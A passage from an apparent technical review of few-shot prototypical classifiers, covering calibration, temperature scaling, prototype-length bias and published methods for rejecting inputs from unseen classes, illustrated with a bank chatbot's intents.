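Dot products and cosines both depend on the position of the origin, which has nothing to do with the task. Mattos and Silva illustrate this with one-dimensional embeddings. One class has examples at −1 and 0, the other at 1 and 2, so the prototypes are −0.5 and 1.5. A dot-product classifier gets all four right. Adding 5 to every number moves the prototypes to 4.5 and 6.5. Every example then has a larger dot product with 6.5, so accuracy falls to 50%.

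Accuracy alone understates the problem, because the dot-product classifier is also confident in its error. The example at 4 belongs to the first class, but its dot products with the two prototypes are 18 and 26, so the softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9997. Squared distance gives the right class a probability of 0.998 both before and after the shift.

Dot products can also make a class impossible to predict. If one prototype lies between the others, for instance at (1, 1) when the others are at (0, 0) and (2, 2), no query scores highest with that prototype. Mattos and Silva built a three-class task in which one class had two separate clusters, so its mean fell between the other two classes. As the clusters moved apart, accuracy on that class dropped to zero. Giving all prototypes unit length prevents this exact failure, because no point on a sphere lies between other points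 on it.

Centring is the usual remedy for a badly placed origin. *SimpleShot* (2019) subtracts the mean embedding of the training classes from every embedding, then divides each result by its length. The subtraction changes the directions of the embeddings, which are all that remains after normalising.

An idealised case shows what this does to confidence. Suppose all embeddings have unit length, their mean $m$ has a squared length of 0.56, and each has a dot product of 0.56 with $m$. Centring and normalising then turn a cosine of $a$ into

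$$\frac{a - 0.56}{0.44}$$

Centring lowers the cosine between two unrelated inputs from 0.56 to 0, and between two inputs of the same class from 0.70 to 0.32. Every gap between cosines grows by a factor of about 2.3, which has the same effect as multiplying the scale by 2.3. With five classes and a scale of 10, a query whose highest cosine exceeded the others by 0.14 before centring goes from a confidence of 0.50 to 0.86, while all predictions stay the same. A temperature fitted before centring is therefore wrong afterwards. Centring can improve accuracy only where the embeddings depart from this ideal pattern.

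Centring can also hide remote unseen inputs. As an invented example, suppose an unseen input outside the cone has a dot product of 0.3 with $m$ and 0.4 with the nearest prototype, while a difficult known-class query has 0.56 and 0.63. Their raw cosines with the nearest prototype, 0.40 and 0.63, are easy to tell apart, but after centring they become 0.15 and 0.16. This risk arises wherever a low cosine with every prototype is what identifies an input as foreign. Close unseen inputs lie inside the cone and do not have this low cosine, so centring does not remove it.

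### Classes with few examples

Many builders normalise twice, once for each embedding and once for the mean. The second step lowers the scores of classes with few examples. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own*, work out why. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine between two examples of a class. The mean $m_c$ of $n$ unit-length examples has the expected squared length

$$\lVert m_c\rVert^2 = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

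With few examples, their individual quirks don't cancel, so the mean is longer. A new query of the class has the same expected dot product with the mean whatever $n$ is. Normalising divides that dot product by the length of the mean, and a longer mean gives a lower cosine. Kim and Baek confirmed this on photographs of aircraft:

| Photographs in the prototype | Dot product with the mean | Length of the mean | Cosine with the prototype |
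|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Suppose the bank adds a sixth intent with a single example request. Let two requests with the same intent have a cosine of $\rho = 0.70$ and unrelated ones 0.56. A request for the new service then has a cosine of 0.70 with its own prototype and about 0.64 with each of the five older ones. At a scale of 10, its softmax confidence is 0.26, while a request for one of the older services gets 0.53, even though the first request is no more doubtful. Squared distance to the plain mean has the same bias, since the expected distance to the right prototype is $(1-\rho)(1+1/n)$, or 0.60 for one example and 0.36 for five.

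Kim and Baek's length-calibrated prototypes undo the loss. The method uses the cosines among a prototype's own examples to estimate what fraction of similarity the prototype has lost, then lengthens it to match. A strength $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the lost similarity is restored. In the bank example, full strength gives both customers a confidence of about 0.52. The estimate needs at least two examples per class, so the builder would have to use a value from the other intents for the new one. A cruder option is to skip the second normalisation, which works because the dot product with the plain mean doesn't depend on $n$.

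The correction reduces the total number of errors but adds some on the classes learned first. Kim and Baek started with 60 aircraft types that had many photographs each, then added 40 types with five each. Applying the correction at full strength raised accuracy on the new types from 42.3% to 68.5% but lowered it on the old ones from 83.2% to 67.7%. Overall accuracy was highest at half strength, at 69.6%, compared with 66.8% without the correction.

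They measured only accuracy, but a longer prototype also raises the scores of unseen inputs. In the bank example, an unrelated request's score with the new intent rises from 0.56 to 0.67. That is no higher than its score with a corrected older intent, so one threshold can work for all six intents. But if the builder keeps the threshold she used before the correction, the classifier will accept more unseen requests.

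### The scale sets most of the confidence

The limit of 0.65 for five classes and unscaled cosines is one case of a general formula. With a scale $s$ and $N$ classes, the softmax confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-2s}}$$

Few queries come near this limit, because real prototypes rarely lie opposite one another. The table gives the limit for five classes, the confidence of a query exactly on its prototype when the five prototypes are spread as evenly as possible, and the confidence of a query whose cosine with the nearest prototype is 0.3 higher than with each of the other four. A gap of 0.3 is more typical of an encoder whose embeddings are crowded together.

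| Scale | Limit | On an evenly spread prototype | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 10 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.83 |
| 20 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.99 |

If 83% of the queries with a lead of 0.3 get the right label, then for those queries a classifier with a scale of 10 is calibrated, one with a scale of 1 is underconfident by 0.58, and one with a scale of 20 is overconfident by 0.16. All three classifiers assign the same labels, so a report that a cosine-based classifier is over- or underconfident means little unless it also states the scale.

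Squared distance tends to grow with the number of dimensions, because it adds up one squared difference per dimension. Shen and Liu (2018), in *Tackling Early Sparse Gradients in Softmax Activation Using Leaky Squared Euclidean Distance*, found squared distances as large as 1,500 at the start of training on miniImageNet, where the embeddings have 1,600 dimensions. If the squared distance to the nearest of five prototypes is 10 less than to each of the others, the softmax confidence is 0.9998, even though 10 is less than 1% of 1,500. The distances dropped sharply within 100 training steps. A frozen encoder that was never trained on this loss doesn't get that correction, so its softmax confidence is close to arbitrary until the builder sets a scale.

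The scale used during training also affects the encoder. Oreshkin and colleagues derived that a very small scale moves each query towards its own prototype and away from all the others equally, while with a very large scale only misclassified queries have any effect, and they move away from the nearest wrong prototype. Accuracy peaked between these extremes, and the best scale differed between datasets. They propose learning the scale along with the encoder, but tuned it on validation data for their reported results. A scale chosen for accuracy may not give calibrated confidences.

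### Fitting a temperature to known-class queries

After training, the builder can change the temperature without changing which class the classifier predicts. Temperature scaling picks the temperature that gives the lowest average log loss on held-out queries with known labels. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this single number often calibrated ordinary neural networks better than methods with many more parameters.

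For the bank's 100 held-out requests, the best temperature is about 1.9 if the losing classes share the remaining probability equally. Mean confidence falls from 0.96 to 0.74 in the top bin, from 0.75 to 0.48 in the middle bin and from 0.55 to 0.37 in the bottom bin, and the ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The top bin is still slightly overconfident, while the other two are now underconfident, so no single temperature fits all three. The ECE of 0.08 is also optimistic, because it is measured on the same requests used to set the temperature.

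In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the fit has exactly one best temperature if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out queries. If it makes none, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class for every input. This can easily happen when building a few-shot classifier, because one that is right 95% of the time has a 28% chance of classifying all of 25 held-out queries correctly, assuming independent errors.

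Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any temperature that makes the classifier more confident, or smoothing the fit slightly. The first suggestion works badly with unscaled cosines, because such a classifier usually needs to become much more confident, and the rule would keep its confidence below 0.65 for five classes. It is better to start from a scale of about 10 or to use smoothing.

Finding held-out queries is the other difficulty. Mattos and Silva object that few-shot tasks have no labelled data to spare, and in their own test they fitted the temperature to the support set. If they also computed the prototypes from those examples, the examples lay closer to the prototypes than new queries would, and the fitted temperature was too low. Temperature scaling only halved their ECE of 0.44, but fitting on held-out queries might have reduced it further. It would still not have removed the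 error, because changing the temperature cannot undo the shift of the origin.

A more flexible correction could undo the shift in the origin. Matrix scaling replaces the temperature with a full matrix of weights and one offset per class. With five classes, that takes 30 parameters, more than the bank's 25 examples. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes an answer, so it can't fix the many wrong answers that a shifted origin produces.

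Queries can also come from episodes built from other labelled classes, such as the validation classes that Oreshkin and colleagues used. The temperature then carries over only if the bank's intents are about as hard to tell apart as those classes. Prototypical networks trained in episodes may need little correction, given the ECEs of 0.009 to 0.034 in Snell and Zemel's tests, so the case for fitting a temperature is strongest with a frozen encoder.

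### What temperature can't do for unseen inputs

A higher temperature lowers the confidence on both unseen inputs and known-class queries. It separates the two better only if it changes how they rank by confidence, which can happen only with more than two classes. Suppose there are five classes, and one query's top score, before division by the temperature, is 3 above each of the other four. Another query's top score is 1.7 above the second and 10 above the rest. At a temperature of 0.5, the first query has the higher confidence, 0.99 against 0.97. At a temperature of 2, the second does, 0.69 against 0.53. Tuning the temperature may therefore shift the AUROC a little in either direction.

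It can't separate two inputs whose scores differ only by a constant. Mattei and Loureiro write the probabilities at temperature $\tau$ in terms of the original probabilities $p_k$:

$$p_k^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

The probabilities after temperature scaling depend only on the original probabilities and the temperature, so two inputs that start with the same probabilities have the same probabilities at every temperature. For example, the bank's transfer request and the remote request, whose squared distances to the prototypes are all 20 larger, both get a top probability of 0.91 at a temperature of 1, 0.63 at 2 and 0.36 at 5.

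A non-linear change to the distances can tell them apart. Shen and Liu's leaky distance leaves squared distances up to a limit $a$ as they are and multiplies the excess by a small number $r$:

$$d' = a + r\,(d - a) \quad\text{for } d > a$$

On miniImageNet they used $a = 4$ and $r = 0.01$. With these values, the transfer request gets a confidence of 0.65 and the remote one 0.21, close to the 0.20 of a guess. They introduced the change to improve training, and it raised 1-shot accuracy from 48.3% to 51.7% and 5-shot accuracy from 67.9% to 68.4%. They did not test it on unseen inputs. On the character dataset Omniglot they set $a$ to 0, which turns the method into an ordinary temperature of 100 and removes the benefit for remote inputs.

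The leaky distance still grows without limit, so the classifier still becomes overconfident, but farther from the prototypes. With prototypes at −1 and +1, a query at 10 gets a confidence of 0.60 instead of almost 1, but a query at 100 gets 0.98.

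## Training with examples that stand in for unseen classes

Changing the distance or temperature after an encoder is trained only affects how the classifier scores its embeddings. So if the encoder places an unseen input on top of a prototype, the training has to change. Several research groups have therefore given each episode some queries that belong to none of its classes, and penalised the network for scoring them highly.

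Suppose an encoder is trained on requests sent to the chatbots of many businesses. One episode might take its five classes from an insurer's chatbot and use "book me a flight to Oslo", a request from a travel agent's chatbot, as a stand-in unknown. Nobody has to label the request by hand, because the training data already shows which chatbot it came from. In a later episode, the travel agent's intents may form the support set, and the same request is then a known-class query. The encoder therefore has to place flight requests close to the flight prototype and away from the insurer's prototypes, instead of learning to treat them as unknown in every episode.

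The published methods differ mainly in whether they penalise raw similarity or softmax confidence, and this choice affects which unseen inputs they can detect.

### O-Proto's three losses

Tan and colleagues called their network O-Proto. Each training example combines a known-class query $x$ of class $y$ from one task, a stand-in $x'$ from another, and at most five classes with 20 support examples each. Let $F(x,k)$ be the cosine between a query and prototype $k$, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. One loss is the usual softmax loss on these similarities, with a scale of 10. Another penalises a stand-in whose similarity to the closest prototype exceeds 0.4:

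$$L_{\text{ood}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \max_k F(x',k) - 0.4\bigr)$$

The last penalises a known-class query whose similarity to its own prototype is below 0.8:

$$L_{\text{gt}} = \max\bigl(0,\ 0.8 - F(x,y)\bigr)$$

The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three terms. If the mapping is $(1+\cos)/2$, the limit of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine of −0.2. If all of an encoder's cosines were positive, as when its embeddings lie in a narrow cone, every stand-in would exceed that limit, so the loss also forces the embeddings to spread out.

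Tan and colleagues added $L_{\text{gt}}$ because they expected that pushing stand-ins away would otherwise shrink all the similarities. For example, suppose a known-class query has a similarity of 0.95 to its own prototype and 0.55 to the others, and the stand-in reaches 0.75. The stand-in's penalty is then 0.35, which the encoder could remove by lowering every similarity by 0.35. The softmax loss would stay the same, since it depends only on differences between similarities, and the stand-in would still be just 0.20 below the known-class query. $L_{\text{gt}}$ adds a penalty of 0.20 for the known-class query, whose similarity is now 0.60. Shifting all similarities by the same amount cannot bring the sum of the two penalties below 0.20. Both penalties reach zero only if the known-class query scores at least 0.4 higher than the stand-in.

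The tests used Amazon reviews and real chatbot requests. Class error is the share of known-class queries that get the wrong label, before any rejection. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Losses | Reviews, EER | Reviews, class error | Requests, EER | Requests, class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss only | 46.5% | 7.3% | 26.9% | 32.5% |
| With $L_{\text{gt}}$ | 47.8% | 7.4% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
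| With $L_{\text{ood}}$ | 24.7% | 9.7% | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| All three | 24.0% | 9.1% | 24.1% | 29.6% |

On reviews, the class error rose from 7.3% to 9.1%. This seems worthwhile because, at the EER threshold, the share of known-class reviews that the network either mislabelled or rejected fell from 47.6% to 29.1%.

Nearly all of the gain came from $L_{\text{ood}}$. Shrinking similarities could still be a problem even though $L_{\text{gt}}$ contributed little, because the EER depends only on how the inputs rank, and a shift shared by all inputs doesn't change the ranking. Someone using a fixed threshold would notice the shift immediately. Tan and colleagues also found that test results varied less from epoch to epoch with all three losses.

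The EER fell by 22.5 points on reviews but by only 2.8 on chatbot requests. Tan and colleagues point out that some of the chatbots serve similar businesses, so a request borrowed from one may be close to the intents of another. The review test was also easier to train for, because its unseen inputs came from other product categories, as the stand-ins did. The smaller gain on real unsupported requests is probably the better guide for the bank.

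### ProtoInfoMax, and an O-Proto that barely helps

Ni'mah and colleagues replaced these losses with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the known-class queries $x$ and the stand-ins $x'$, and with the minus signs that the paper leaves out, it is

$$L = -\operatorname{mean}\,\log F(x) - \operatorname{mean}\,\log\bigl(1 - F(x')\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the similarity to the support set's prototypes, and it must lie between 0 and 1 for the logarithms to exist. Ni'mah and colleagues present the loss as a way to maximise the mutual information between prototypes and known-class queries, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In practice, the loss differs from O-Proto's mainly in that its penalty has no margin. A stand-in with a similarity of 0.4 adds nothing to O-Proto's loss but adds 0.51 to this one, where the penalty reaches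 zero only when the similarity does.

The variant ProtoInfoMax++ also uses keywords, which are words that are frequent in a text but rare elsewhere. It averages their word vectors, giving rarer words more weight. The network then makes three comparisons: query with prototype, query keywords with support keywords, and the two sentence embeddings with each other after each is multiplied by its keyword vector. The total loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses from the three comparisons.

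These are the test results with two known classes and 100 support examples:

| Network | Sentiment, EER | Sentiment, class error | Intents, EER | Intents, class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prototypical network | 38.7% | 28.5% | 52.5% | 31.6% |
| O-Proto | 37.5% | 40.9% | 48.2% | 37.3% |
| ProtoInfoMax | 27.8% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 25.6% |
| ProtoInfoMax++ | 24.5% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 22.5% |

On sentiment, the new networks were better than the plain network at rejecting unseen reviews but worse at labelling reviews from known classes. On intents, they were better at both, so the method does not always increase labelling errors. As with the reliability diagrams, the test tasks influenced the choice of training epochs.

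O-Proto cut the EER by 22.5 points in the original paper, but by only 1.2 points when Ni'mah and colleagues tested it on the same kind of reviews. They suggest that the difference may come from the software, the hardware or the training settings. They trained for 60 epochs because of limited computing power, while Tan and colleagues trained for 5,000.

Short training is the most convincing of these explanations, because the plain network also did much worse than in the original paper by Tan and colleagues, with a class error on reviews of 28.5% compared with 7.3%. All the networks in the later comparison were therefore probably far from their best. ProtoInfoMax++ reached an EER of 24.5%, about the same as the 24.0% originally reported for O-Proto, but its class error was more than three times as high. The encoders and test samples differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They may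 mean that the cross-entropy objective learns faster, but they are weak evidence that it ends up better.

### Penalising confident probabilities

For images, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, introduced a method called PEELER. Each training episode draws ten classes, five for the support set and five to supply stand-ins. The loss on a stand-in is the negative entropy of its softmax probabilities:

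$$L_o = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With five classes, the loss is lowest, at −1.61, when every class gets a probability of 0.2. A stand-in with the same probabilities as the bank's transfer request, whose softmax confidence was 0.91, would have a loss of −0.39.

Like the softmax, this loss does not measure how far a stand-in is from the prototypes overall. It is at its minimum whenever the stand-in is equally far from all five, even if it lies in the middle of them. PEELER therefore trains the encoder to move unseen inputs to points equally far from the prototypes, but not to move them away from the prototypes, as O-Proto's limit on the raw similarity does.

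PEELER also replaces squared Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance. An additional branch of the network looks at the support examples and predicts how much weight each dimension should get for each class. Liu and colleagues measured the AUROC of both parts on 600 5-way episodes from miniImageNet:

| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prototypical network | 0.589 | 0.660 |
| With entropy loss | 0.609 | 0.679 |
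| With learned weights per dimension | 0.587 | 0.665 |
| With both (PEELER) | 0.617 | 0.699 |

The entropy loss alone raised AUROC by about 0.02. The margin of error on each figure is 0.006 or 0.007, so the gain is probably real, but an AUROC of 0.617 is still poor. Known-class accuracy didn't fall, and it rose slightly with both parts.

Later papers report a larger advantage for PEELER. The comparison table in *Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* lists a 1-shot AUROC of 0.518 for a plain prototypical network and 0.606 for a new version of PEELER, a gap of 0.088 instead of the original 0.028. PEELER did no better than before, so the gap grew because the plain network did much worse, even though it was more accurate on known classes than the one Liu and colleagues had used. Such tables often combine results from different sources. *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the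 Open World* (2024), a review of the field, takes all the results in its comparison from the original papers. Ablations, in which researchers switch one component of their own system on and off, are more reliable evidence of what the stand-ins contribute.

### A margin on the energy

*Glocal Energy-based Learning* introduces a method called GEL, which trains a separate score for rejection. The score is an energy, computed from the similarity scores $s_k$ as

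$$E = -\log\sum_k \exp(s_k)$$

The energy is low when a query is close to at least one prototype. Training penalises known-class queries with an energy above −1 and stand-ins with an energy below 1. (The formula in the paper reverses the sign for stand-ins, which contradicts the paper's description.) Lowering all the scores by the same amount raises the energy, so this loss, unlike PEELER's, pushes stand-ins away from all the prototypes at once.

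GEL adds a second energy that compares small regions of the query image with regions of the support images. It is there to catch unseen objects that resemble a known class overall but differ in some detail. These are the ablation results for 5-way 1-shot episodes:

| Version | miniImageNet, AUROC | tieredImageNet, AUROC | miniImageNet, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.699 | 0.717 | 79.4% |
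| With energy loss | 0.720 | 0.736 | 77.9% |
| With regional comparison | 0.725 | 0.741 | 75.0% |
| With both energies added (GEL) | 0.737 | 0.759 | 74.1% |

In the comparison table, GEL beats the plain prototypical network by 0.22 on miniImageNet, but the energy loss accounts for only about 0.02 of that. Much of the lead was already present in the baseline, which uses a stronger pretrained encoder and adjusts the prototypes to one another. The FPR95 is still 74.1%, which is too high for a bank to run a chatbot on one example per intent.

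### Prototypes for the unseen

Huang and colleagues instead give the classifier an extra "negative" prototype that represents everything outside its known classes. A small network, the generator, computes it from the prototypes of the known classes. The classifier rejects a query that is more similar to the negative prototype than to any known one. In training, each stand-in is labeled as belonging to the negative prototype, and the loss is an ordinary softmax loss over $N+1$ classes.

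Negative prototypes are meant to avoid choosing a threshold by hand. Huang and colleagues simulated 45,000 tasks with a version of PEELER and found that the best threshold for each varied widely between 0 and 1. A negative prototype sets a different limit for each task, and even for each query.

They compared several generators by F1-score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the known classes and the unseen group. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, PEELER scored at most 41.4 across the four thresholds they tried. The same training on a stronger classifier reached 45.3 at a threshold of 0.5. Using the plain average of the five prototypes as the negative prototype gave 45.6, only 0.3 more than the stronger classifier with a threshold. An attention network that also uses prototypes from the training classes and produces five negative prototypes instead of one raised the score to 48.2. Adding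 word vectors for the class names raised it to 50.1.

The version with class names had an AUROC of 0.729 on 1-shot tasks and 0.821 on 5-shot tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained on pairs of tasks, using the known-class queries from each task as stand-ins for unseen classes in the other. This increased the 1-shot AUROC of the version without class names from 0.718 to 0.724, which is within the margin of error.

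Even with a negative prototype, the classifier's decision doesn't depend on absolute distance. If a request's cosine similarities to the five intents and to the negative prototype all fall by the same amount, the decision stays the same. *Learning Unknowns from Unknowns* (2024) gives the negative prototypes their own temperature and adds a trainable constant to their similarities. That constant works much like a threshold shared by all tasks, and the negative prototype was meant to replace such a threshold.

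Liu and colleagues raise another objection, that methods with a single extra class assume the encoder can gather every unseen class into one cluster, although unseen inputs may have nothing in common. For the bank, the encoder would have to put a question about mortgages and a string of random letters in the same cluster. Using five negative prototypes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### None of the above

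The same problem arises in relation classification, the task of naming how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. If the support set covers "contains" and "founded by", the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879" matches neither, so the right answer is "none of the above". Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Density-Aware Prototypical Network for Few-Shot Relation Classification*, also object to gathering unseen inputs in one cluster. Their network, D-Proto, has a loss that moves each stand-in away from every known example without drawing the stand-ins together.

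When D-Proto classifies a query, it multiplies two numbers. The first compares how densely other embeddings surround the query with how densely they surround its neighbours. The second is the squared distance to the nearest prototype divided by the squared distance to the farthest. This ratio is 2/7, or 0.29, for the bank's transfer request and 22/27, or 0.81, for the remote request whose squared distances are all 20 larger, although both requests have the same softmax confidence.

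Wu and colleagues tested 5-way 5-shot episodes on FewRel, a dataset of 100 relations, and varied the share of unseen queries from 15% to 50%. D-Proto's average F1-score was 78.5, compared with 73.0 for O-Proto and 76.8 for a network with learned vectors for "none of the above". Removing the loss on stand-ins lowered D-Proto's score by 1.0 point, to 77.5, while removing the distance ratio lowered it by 8.1 points, to 70.4.

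### When the real unknowns differ from the stand-ins

All of these methods rely on the stand-ins resembling the unseen inputs the classifier will receive in use. Most of the experiments hardly test this. In the image experiments, the stand-ins come from the training classes of a dataset and the unseen test inputs come from its test classes, so the classes are new but the type of picture is the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only images from other categories and leave other kinds of data and deliberately misleading inputs for later work.

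*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* tests the assumption more directly, using ordinary classifiers with many examples per class. One of its training methods, the entropic open-set loss, trains the classifier to assign equal probabilities to all classes for every stand-in, much like PEELER's entropy loss. Most methods in the comparison did well on the classes that had supplied stand-ins but poorly on new classes, especially in the harder tests. Hein and colleagues' penalty on noise had a similar weakness, since it barely changed confidence on photographs that resembled the known classes.

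The few-shot case may be somewhat more favourable, because the stand-ins change from episode to episode and the encoder can't memorise a fixed set of them. But some training methods fail in few-shot testing because every class is new to the encoder, including the "known" ones in the support set. The Objectosphere loss, for example, trains a network to produce short embeddings for unseen classes, so the embeddings of the "known" classes may become short as well. Kozerawski and Turk (2021) combined this loss with PEELER in *One-Class Meta-Learning* and got a 1-shot AUROC of 0.548, compared with 0.626 for plain thresholding.

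If the bank's stand-ins all come from chatbots in other industries, the encoder can learn to separate them just by whether a request is about money, and the classifier will still accept an unsupported request like "raise my credit limit". Stand-ins from other banks are harder and more useful, but some will be reworded versions of requests that the bank's own chatbot supports. The bank would have to remove these by hand, because otherwise the loss would push supported requests away from their prototypes.

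In *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns*, Song, Zhang and Lin (2022) take stand-ins from the support images. Their method finds the parts of a photograph that determine its class, suppresses them, and repeats the search until mostly background is left. It then fine-tunes the classifier to assign the background features to extra prototypes. This needs no outside data, and they report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks. But background may be a poor substitute for an unseen class that resembles the known ones, such as Labradors when the known classes are Newfoundlands and pugs.

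### Classifiers that need no separate unknowns

Kozerawski and Turk would rather avoid the assumption altogether. They replace the question "which of these classes?" with a separate yes-or-no question for each class. In their Meta-BCE method, the probability that a query belongs to class $c$ depends on its distance $d$ to that class's prototype and a learned number $t$:

$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(d + t)}$$

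The probabilities of different classes don't have to add up to one, so a query that is far from every prototype can get a low value for all of them. The other method, OCML, uses a network to turn each prototype into the weights of a small yes-or-no classifier. Neither method needs a separate group of unknown classes in training. The loss still needs counterexamples, which come from the other classes in the episode. For example, when the network learns to recognise transfer requests, the balance requests act as the unknowns.

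With only one known class, both methods clearly beat a threshold on the distance. Their 5-shot AUROCs on miniImageNet were 0.850 and 0.854, against 0.742. With five known classes, the result depended on the encoder. Kozerawski and Turk added their methods to FEAT, a few-shot classifier that adjusts the prototypes of a task to one another. These are the 5-shot AUROCs:

| Rejection method | Small four-layer encoder | ResNet-18 encoder |
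|---|---|---|
| Threshold on FEAT's own scores | 0.595 | 0.727 |
| Meta-BCE | 0.669 | 0.667 |
| OCML | 0.680 | 0.682 |

With the stronger encoder, the plain threshold ranked queries best, but the one-class methods were better at the final decision. With ResNet-18, Meta-BCE scored 73.3% and the plain threshold 63.9%, where the score is the average of the share of known-class queries accepted and labelled correctly and the share of unseen-class queries rejected. With one example per class, however, Meta-BCE dropped to 34.7%, possibly because queries lie farther from a prototype made from a single example, so a distance limit that suits larger support sets rejects too many of them.

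SnaTCHer, which the GEL paper includes in its comparison, also uses no stand-ins. It replaces one prototype with the query and measures how much FEAT's adjusted set of prototypes changes. One version has the same known-class accuracy as FEAT in all four tests on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, so it almost certainly uses the same trained network. On miniImageNet, its AUROC was 0.683 for 1-shot and 0.774 for 5-shot tasks, compared with 0.570 and 0.632 when the score was the entropy of FEAT's softmax. Changing the score raised AUROC by 0.11 and 0.14 without retraining, while the entropy loss in PEELER and the energy loss in GEL each raised it by about 0.02.

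### Few-shot results from 2025 and 2026

Work from 2025 still relies on the same ideas. *Few-Shot Generalized Category Discovery With Retrieval-Guided Decision Boundary Enhancement* (2025) sorts existing methods into three groups: those that use special losses (e.g. PEELER and GEL), those that compare prototypes before and after a transformation (e.g. SnaTCHer), and those that use negative prototypes.

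*ProtoConNet* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains its rejection step on known classes only, by moving each image's embedding towards its class prototype. If an image isn't similar enough to the prototype of its predicted class, CLIP labels it instead. On a test that included 29 unseen types of car, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 81.4% with one image encoder. CLIP alone reached 70.9%, so much of the gain may come from CLIP's labels for the cars. The result is weak evidence about rejection, because accuracy doesn't measure how many unseen images the system identified as unseen. The cars were also easy to tell apart from the known classes, which were mostly animals, food and everyday objects.

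The video benchmark by Berti and colleagues, from 2026, is more informative, because it compares three ways of using stand-ins on the same two models. One is the entropic open-set loss. Another adds a "garbage" prototype, which starts at random and is the same for every task. The last, a residual discriminator, subtracts the features of the closest class from those of the query and feeds the difference to a small network. That network learns to separate correctly labelled known-class queries from stand-ins. These are the AUROCs for 5-way 5-shot episodes, averaged over the five datasets:

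| Training | SAFSAR | STRM |
|---|---|---|
| No stand-ins | 0.840 | 0.706 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 0.852 | 0.765 |
| Garbage prototype | 0.802 | 0.765 |
| Residual discriminator | 0.879 | 0.820 |

The entropy loss helped STRM much more than it helped SAFSAR. SAFSAR's raw cosine may have left less room for improvement than STRM's softmax confidence, but the models' different encoders may also explain the gap.

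Training with stand-ins also made STRM's confidence easier to use with a fixed cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5 on NTURGBD, the share of correct accept-or-reject decisions rose from 50.9% to 75.8% with the entropy loss and to 80.8% with the discriminator. Known-class accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.1% with the entropy loss and to 93.3% with the discriminator.

The garbage prototype was the least dependable. In 1-shot tests of SAFSAR on UCF101, a dataset of everyday human actions, it reduced the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.752 and known-class accuracy from 95.0% to 80.0%. One likely weakness is that all tasks share the same garbage prototype, so it can't adapt to the classes in the support set, whereas the prototypes generated by Huang and colleagues' method can.

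The discriminator had the highest AUROC in nine of the ten 5-shot comparisons. Part of its lead with SAFSAR may come from longer training. On UCF101 and HMDB51, another human-action dataset, Berti and colleagues stopped training the other versions after 1,000 steps because they had begun to overfit, but the version with the discriminator could train for longer. Its known-class accuracy on HMDB51 was 85.2%, against 79.7% without stand-ins, so its encoder was probably better in general. On the other three datasets, where this difference in training didn't arise, the discriminator still raised SAFSAR's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05.

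## Scores that keep the absolute distance to the prototypes

A builder with a frozen encoder can't train it on examples that stand in for unknown inputs, but can still replace the score. The simplest replacement is the distance to the nearest prototype, and the classifier rejects any input whose distance exceeds a limit. The bank's transfer request has a squared distance of 2 to its nearest prototype, and the remote request has a squared distance of 22. Both have a softmax confidence of 0.91, but a limit of 10 on the squared distance accepts the transfer request and rejects the remote one.

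How well the distance to the nearest prototype detects unseen inputs depends heavily on the encoder. In tests by Kvinge and colleagues, this score reached an AUROC of 0.892 on bird photographs with a pretrained ResNet-18, but only 0.667 with the small four-layer encoder common in few-shot research.

Using a single limit also assumes that all classes are equally spread out. Suppose customers ask about their rewards in much the same words, but report lost cards in many different ways. Nearly all the rewards questions are within a squared distance of 1 from their prototype, while the lost-card reports are between 3 and 8 from theirs. "Can I give my points to my sister?", which the chatbot doesn't support, is at a squared distance of 3 from the rewards prototype. A limit of 4 accepts this question and rejects many reports of lost cards. Lowering the limit to 2 rejects all the lost-card reports,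 and raising it to 8 accepts even more unsupported questions about rewards.

### Dividing by the distance to the other prototypes

A ratio of distances adapts the limit to the task. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, analyse the distance to the nearest prototype divided by the average distance to the others. With $C$ classes, plain distances $d_k$ and nearest class $j$, the ratio is

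$$U(z) = \frac{d_j(z)}{\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq j} d_k(z)}$$

The ratio is 0 on a prototype and approaches 1 far from all of them. With prototypes at −1 and +1, it is 0 at $z=1$ and 9/11, or 0.82, at $z=10$, where the softmax confidence is almost exactly 1. The ratio is 0.58 for the bank's transfer request and 0.92 for the remote request.

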